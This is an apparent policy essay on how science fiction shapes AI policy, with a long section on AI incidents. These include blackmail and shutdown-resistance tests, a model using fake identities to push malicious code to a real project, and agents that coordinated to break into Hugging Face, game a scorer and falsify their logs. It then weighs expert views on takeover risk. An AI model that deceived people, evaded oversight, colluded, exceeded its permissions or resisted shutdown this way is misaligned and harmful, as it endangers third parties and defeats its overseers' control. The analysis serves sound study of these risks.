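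Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) states the conclusion more firmly than the experiments allow. The experiments show that good stories improve a model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem, just as relief from aspirin doesn't show that a headache came from a lack of aspirin. A direct test would compare models trained with and without the rebellion stories, and Kutasov and colleagues report no such comparison. They also reduced the misbehaviour to about zero with a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no rebellion stories or kindly robots. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's smaller models, and the researchers do not think the method would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward.

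If AI models learn how to behave partly from stories about AI, films about AI rebellion could cause some misbehaviour, and developers could counteract that influence. This would not make the films forecasts, but an official could reasonably ask a company what its model has learned about how AI systems behave and how the company checked.

### What fiction is good for

A story can raise a possibility that officials had not considered. This is useful even if the possibility is unlikely, provided that someone then finds out how likely it is.

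Stories are also good for rehearsing decisions. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that the US Marines use science fiction to imagine future wars, that the Army Cyber Institute models threats in graphic novels, and that military academies teach a thriller called *Ghost Fleet*. Officials could use the scene in which Skynet's operators panic to ask who in the ministry may order a system shut down at two in the morning, which services would stop, and whether anyone could run those services by hand. The answers would be useful even if nothing worse than a faulty software update ever happened.

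One story is not enough for planning, because its author has to decide what happens, even if its characters are uncertain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. An official planning for a real future faces that sort of uncertainty. A ministry that rehearses only a Skynet scenario will get better only at responding to that scenario, so it should also rehearse a slow failure with no villain, and a false alarm in which shutting the system down is the mistake.

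Films also help officials explain the risk, since an audience that has seen *Terminator 2* already understands that a machine might resist being switched off. Explaining which parts of the film don't apply is easier in a long conversation than in a headline.

### What fiction does to public opinion

Critics of AI regulation often argue that films have frightened the public and that this fear leads to bad laws. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that relentlessly dystopian stories encourage heavy-handed rules based on hypothetical worst cases. The argument also appears in legal scholarship, where lawmakers are advised to allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before they adopt a pause, a moratorium or a licensing system for AI. One concern is that a pause could be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the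 status quo.

That concern about pauses stands whether or not films had anything to do with it. The claim about films depends on fiction changing what people think about policy, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films freshly in mind. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

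Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most dedicated fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral and tactical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill.

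The fans chose to watch those films, so some other trait of theirs may explain their views. The experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not of growing up with the films. Young and Carpenter could not have found a comparison group of Americans who had never heard of the Terminator. Their result is good evidence against the idea that a slogan frightens the public into opposing a technology, but weaker evidence about whether decades of films have made people more fearful.

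For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter also studied the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by interviewing leading campaigners and attending key events. In an exchange on a political science blog, Carpenter argued that the campaigners were voicing a concern the public already had, although the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect media coverage. Another researcher replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that opinion depends on how the question is asked. Support for the weapons rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. In these studies, an argument about military need moved opinion more than a frightening name did.

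Fiction can affect attitudes in ways critics don't usually mention. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. They did not reduce people's trust in politics, although most people had expected them to.

Interviews better show how people use these stories. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up anyway.

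Most of the students thought science fiction exaggerated a real problem. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Many put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. They could describe a disaster in detail, often by just naming a film, but when Vicsek and Pinter asked them to describe a good future, they tended to mention robots that did the washing-up. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI, and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

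A sample of 60 students in one city can't show how common any of this is. But a few of the students had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film, and officials should take that possibility seriously. Films might make the public too relaxed about AI as well as too frightened of it.

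### Presidents who were moved by fiction

The best-documented case of a film affecting policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, he interrupted a White House meeting on arms talks to describe the plot, while some members of Congress in the room tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

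The concern predated the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into networked computers. Ware also advised the screenwriters, who doubted that a military computer would be open to telephone calls. He told them that officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. The government had already acted on a related problem. *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes an order from Gerald Ford's administration that had the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, help protect private networks from Soviet interception. A draft of Reagan's directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated 1 September 1983, less than three months after the screening.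 This speed suggests that officials already had much of the material, and the film seems to have brought an old problem to the president's attention.

Reagan's first response to *WarGames* was close to ideal. He asked a narrow question and waited for people who knew the subject to answer it. The computer in the film is an AI that comes close to launching missiles by itself, but Reagan asked about computer break-ins. His advisers had evidence about those because American spies were already breaking into Soviet and Chinese computers.

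The policy was only partly sound. The experts had been right about the danger, but that did not settle who should have the power to deal with it. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the policy a positive step. But the policy put the National Security Agency in charge of securing all the country's computers, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving a spy agency that role at home, and Kaplan records that he got a law passed to override the policy. A letter from the National Security Council (1992) shows that the president signed a revised directive in July 1990.

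In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that congressional committees watched clips of the film too, while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and that someone described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still in force. Writing for New America, Bankston says he thinks the act may be deeply flawed.

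Reagan's missile defence programme, which critics called "Star Wars", went less well. New America traces it partly to a group of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals whose reports supplied some of the language for his speech of March 1983, and says he consulted few if any of his own experts before announcing it. But he did have military advice on the general idea. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* describes a meeting that February at which the navy's most senior officer urged him to back research on missile defence. He seems to have lacked a technical judgement on whether anyone could build such a defence. The government spent billions of dollars and got very little that could reliably stop a missile.

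The influence of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is harder to establish. Reagan saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Some people credit it with turning him towards arms control. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that this is "just not true", because the president had formed his views on nuclear weapons well before. An aide has reason to protect a president's reputation for independent judgement, but other evidence supports Weinberg. Reagan's government was already negotiating with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons, and he concluded in the diary entry that the country needed a deterrent and must never have a nuclear war, which was already his policy. A few weeks after seeing the film, he was briefed on the real plans for nuclear war, and he later compared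 the two. The treaty people usually have in mind came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow, so the film can have been at most a small part of the explanation.

Bill Clinton's case looks more like *WarGames*. He read *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel by Richard Preston about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether it was plausible. In April 1998 he met a group of outside scientists that included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prizewinner who had warned about biological weapons for decades. His administration then asked Congress for more money for biodefence, including a stockpile of medicines. The novel wasn't the only reason, since a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995 and Clinton had signed a directive on terrorism that same year. Some specialists thought the administration was exaggerating the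 threat. But the stockpile was useful against more than one kind of emergency, and in 2001 it supplied antibiotics to people exposed to anthrax sent through the post.

The link between film and policy is weaker still for Joe Biden. In the summer of 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is an AI that has escaped control, and on 30 October he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed's remark allows that Biden was already worried, and the dates show that he was. Biden saw the heads of AI companies at the White House in May and met independent experts in June, before the film opened in July.

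The order required the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and much of the rest dealt with fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs, so it doesn't read like a response to the film either. People still dispute whether it was good policy. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which left little time to find out whether the reporting had made anyone safer.

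## What AI systems have been observed to do

Before the summer of 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might defy the people in charge of them came from scenarios that researchers had written to test for this. Officials still hear about two sets of these tests from 2025.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues that Anthropic published, tested whether models would resort to blackmail. Each model handled email for an invented company, and the messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the less harmful options, so these rates are weak evidence of what a model would do in an ordinary office. In a variant where Opus 4 first considered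 whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

In shutdown tests at Palisade Research, a non-profit group, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then added to the instructions that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that o3 was following the more prominent of two conflicting orders rather than trying to survive.

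*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and generous interpretation, often without proper controls, and much of what they reported did not hold up. Summerfield and colleagues thought that those studying scheming were making similar mistakes, such as describing a model's output in terms of wants and beliefs without testing more ordinary explanations. They did not claim that AI systems could never scheme. A year later, the institute had an incident in which some of the targets were real.

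### A British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had run the test, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the model had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did so in their combined 44 runs.

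In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

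AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it normally did, so Mythos 5 did not escape. To measure what the models could do, AISI had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents with no network restrictions.

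It is hard to say whether the model knew its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged it more likely that the code-hosting site was "genuinely real". The model still seems to have concluded that the developers it found there were part of the exercise.

To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model in these replays that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. This weakens the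 excuse that Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It doesn't rule that out, because the people in the replays were in fact simulated and the model may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also mentioned being tested more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the drop in attacks. Either would lower the attack rate in a test, so the drop alone does not show which is responsible.

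In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic emphasized the testing by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

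### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, in many thousands of small steps over a weekend. The company did not yet know whose AI system it was. One reader called the attack "Literally the plot of terminator 2," and another thought it was closer to the third film.

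OpenAI did not at first know that the system was its own. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff following up the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face knew that its attacker had taken those same credentials.

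The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

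The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They describe how agents fetching software from a shared internal store noticed traces of other agents doing the same. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave a short note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting. "OH MY GOD!" one wrote in its reasoning. "There is a shared message board".

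By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget of computing time gave out hundreds of assignments, and others developed rules for reserving equipment and vetoing each other's plans. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next morning, the agents gained access to files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of them stopped their other work to join in. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of those active on the board at its height. OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the units that process its data, and had downloaded four private collections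 of code. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one of these units, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Most of the agents stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One of those agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

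### What the agents were after

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Many of the agents on the message board had been given one of these unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent. The model seldom gave up, and the longer it worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

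Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check the record of each agent's actions and disqualify any agent that had got its flag without doing the task. They therefore began a large joint effort to fool the scorer, and broke into the company Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got perfect marks by submitting the flags they already had.

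An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour were interested in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to steal answers. The two accounts overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt could help with either aim. Neither account describes any hostility towards Hugging Face or people in general.

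The agents also differed from Skynet in how they treated their own survival. Some of their joint experiments required an agent to risk crashing its own run, or to end it early, so that the others could learn from the result. Agents recruited volunteers and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so volunteering was less of a sacrifice than it appears. Another agent, which had invented one of these experiments, dropped its own version shortly before finishing because the experiment might have made it fail the task.

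Some agents ended their own runs when doing so would better serve their aim. This counts against the idea that capable AI systems will develop a survival instinct like an animal's. It is less of a problem for Russell's example of the coffee robot, which protects itself only for the sake of its task. Given the technical argument, it seems stranger that the agents' aim had widened from their own score to the success of the group. OpenAI thinks this came from training that rewarded models for working together through an official tool.

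The agents generally understood that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One agent declined to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because that would be manipulation. But these objections rarely changed much. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one agent reasoned. "We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One had remarked that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

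The agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained some falsified entries, all of them small and easy to spot. The agents' stated purpose was nearly always to deceive the scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries that the investigators found in transcripts supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI and the investigators may be describing different sets of records, but an official would want OpenAI to confirm this.

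Some of this behaviour had earned rewards earlier in training. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and got full credit. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating had increased during training. This is reward hacking, as with the robot with a bucket over its head, but this system could break into other companies' computers.

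### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company limited them to material from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read came from the last week of that period. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The larger set led them to revise their report substantially. For example, they learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had thought referred to a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

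The three reviewers had six days to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that took the reviewers some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They warn that this may have made those agents seem better intentioned, or better organised, than they were. They saw no sign that Sol had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

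These limits affect some findings more than others. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, so the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The findings about the agents' goals are less certain because they rely on an AI's summary of what other AIs wrote while they worked, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produces its behaviour.

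### Proof of power, warning of takeover, or human failure

People have drawn three main conclusions from the Hugging Face incident, and each has some support in the record.

OpenAI called the incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The record supports the claim that a large group of agents can now do serious damage to a technology company while pursuing an aim that makes little sense, but it gives less support to broader claims about how powerful AI has become. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and kept up an attack for days without human direction. The investigators estimate that together they did things no single agent of similar ability could have done. But much of their access began with passwords that people had left in public. OpenAI also writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives,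 which the investigators' account doesn't support. The agents learned little about the scorer from Hugging Face, and most of them stopped before they could submit anything they had faked. OpenAI sells AI models, so it has some interest in their looking powerful, although it almost certainly didn't want to demonstrate their power this way.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, reads the incident as a warning of AI takeover, a danger she was already writing about years earlier. The case for her reading is that most steps in the technical argument now have a real example. Capable systems pursued something their developers had not intended, and sought access and resources because these would help. They recognised that their actions were out of bounds, and the people responsible did not notice in time. Nobody had told them to do this, and more than nine in ten of the agents on the board joined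 in.

The record shows no attempt to take over. The agents were trying to get marks in a test. They made little effort to hide from people, and those that lost their access mostly waited or reported it to the board. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, this was not loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down without unacceptable losses once it knew about them. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident should therefore raise an official's estimate of how likely it is that training can produce systems that ignore limits and conspire to get round them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would ever want to rule anyone.

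Other commentators, including the law professor Kate Klonick, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, the writer Eryk Salvaggio and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, see a human failure of containment. Klonick also argues that hype about the models leads people towards the wrong fixes. The best evidence for this reading is OpenAI's own chronology. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, they discovered that agents had taken over the store with administrator powers. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for dealing with incidents had not understood what the message board meant.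 A kill switch of the kind in the House bill would not have helped during the attack itself, because nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening.

Better management would probably have prevented the break-in, but the failure of containment explains how the agents got out, not why they tried. In AISI's incident, there was no barrier to fail because the agents were free to use the internet. Most runs still stayed within the exercise, so open access alone does not produce an attack. The behaviour also varied by model. Mythos 5 went after real targets in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did.

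The takeover and containment readings are compatible. OpenAI's handling of the June alarm is an example of the step in the technical argument where people fail to correct a problem in time. The readings conflict only in their strongest forms, which are that the models' behaviour is unimportant as long as containment is sound, and that containment is useless because a capable enough system will always escape. The evidence so far does not rule out either one. OpenAI's containment had gaps that a careful engineer could have closed, so we don't know how well-built containment would have performed. But the agents also exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, and a more capable model would presumably find more of them.

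People still disagree about whether containment can improve as fast as the models do, but a minister can ask a company how it responds to its alarms before that question is settled.

### What to ask about an incident

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that people use "misalignment" for such different behaviours that an official has to find out which one is meant. A few questions help, and none requires technical training.

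An official can begin by asking what the developers or testers had told the system. In four earlier incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after being told, in an outside company's test, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the instructions allowed only one method, and the agents wrote that they were going beyond it. AISI's case falls between the two, because its instructions did not address the point.

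In all these incidents, the models ran without the usual filters against hacking, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. OpenAI's preliminary figures suggest that the tendency to break into outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. However, the research models that companies run internally may lack these protections. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests, and it had to use a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

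It helps to know who investigated an incident and who chose the evidence. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) contrasted the victim's 23-page report with the little that OpenAI had published by then, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The later outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted computing credits worth about $400,000, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage others from letting investigators in. They stand by their findings. They also list what they could not check, which is a good sign in any report.

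The independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found keys on 19 July that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. Someone who read only the independent report could easily think the trouble had ended six days earlier. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work, so the public has only the company's own statements on both points.

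Finally, it matters whether anyone has repeated the test or looked for other cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found a fourth in transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search, though an AI did most of the reading. Results from a small number of runs need similar caution. If AISI divided the 44 uneventful runs equally among those five models, each had about nine. A model that attacked real people in one run out of ten, on average, would still have about a 39% chance of completing nine runs without doing so.

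## How a layperson can weigh experts who disagree

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on ten bills to regulate AI. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk of the worst case, and none of them gave a figure. Shane Cahill of Meta had no precise framework for doing so, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Menin called this answer "flippant at best". A fifth company, SpaceXAI, ignored a subpoena and sent nobody, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

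Three former researchers were more forthcoming. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, warned that companies could easily think they had solved a safety problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

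The council members could not repeat anyone's research, so they had to decide whom to believe.

### What a novice can check

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
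3. what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about novices. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily assess what scientists say about global warming. The layperson first judges expertise, which Anderson ranks from people with no scientific training up to the leaders of the field in question. The layperson then judges honesty, looking for warning signs such as conflicts of interest and a history of misleading statements, and considers whether experts behave responsibly towards other researchers, for instance by sharing data and answering objections instead of repeating themselves. Finally, the layperson checks whether the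 experts who pass these tests agree.

Global warming suits this method because the experts agree. When experts disagree, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. A citizen can do that, but a legislator with a bill to vote on still has to choose. The individual criteria remain useful, though some work much better than others in the AI dispute.

An official can begin with the experts' arguments. Goldman calls statements that a novice can check exoteric and the rest esoteric. Kokotajlo's testimony contained both kinds. He said OpenAI took days to learn of the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own chronology supports him. He also said that the agents "coordinated in secret", which is less accurate, since the agents rarely tried to hide from people and OpenAI's staff had noticed them using message boards before the attack. His most important claim was that the industry is unusually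 likely to mistake a patch for a solution. A novice can't check that claim, but checking the easier ones gives an official some idea of how careful a witness is.

A novice can also check whether each side answers the other's objections. Both sides did in the 2019 Facebook debate about the coffee robot. They had evidently thought about the problem, so an official could rule out bluffing but could not tell which side was right. Goldman warns against judging experts by speed and polish, because coaching can make a witness sound well informed. Marius Hobbhahn's reply to a senator, "Minus 12 months," was memorable, but that is not evidence that it was correct.

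### Which credentials count

Credentials help most when only one side has them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what the word "expert" meant. AI experts are also divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of work, but Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI and LeCun is not.

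Anderson's ranking puts the leaders of the relevant field at the top, but people disagree about which field that is. Building AI systems and studying how they might escape control are different kinds of work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined how much each group knows about the other's subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The safety researchers knew that idea better but were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning methods.

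The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The respondents least familiar with safety research were the least worried.

Field thinks better explanations of the basic ideas would improve the debate. On that view, some doubters are unworried because they have never heard the argument. But they may instead know less about it because they are unworried, since people are more likely to study a worry they find convincing. Astrologers know more about astrology than astronomers do, for example, but that is no reason to believe in it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Nine in ten of the people Field contacted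 did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. About ten respondents at most were safety researchers, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

Neither group's expertise covers the whole question. Whether people lose control of AI also depends on how companies respond to alarms, how governments behave towards rivals and how well engineers secure power grids, and winning a machine-learning prize doesn't qualify someone to judge those things.

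Mizrahi is more sceptical still in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements or even random guesses. That would be a reason to put little trust in anyone's forecast, including officials' own instincts, since officials are novices.

### When experts share a source

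How much more weight three expert warnings deserve than one depends on whether the experts reached their views separately. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each expert is three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. A single warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Three warnings from experts who reached their views separately raise the odds to 27 to 9, or 75%. If the second and third experts only repeated what the first one told them, the probability stays at 25%.

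According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Agreement from a guru's followers adds none, because they would agree either way. Experts who have read the same work and checked it for themselves fall somewhere between such followers and fully independent experts.

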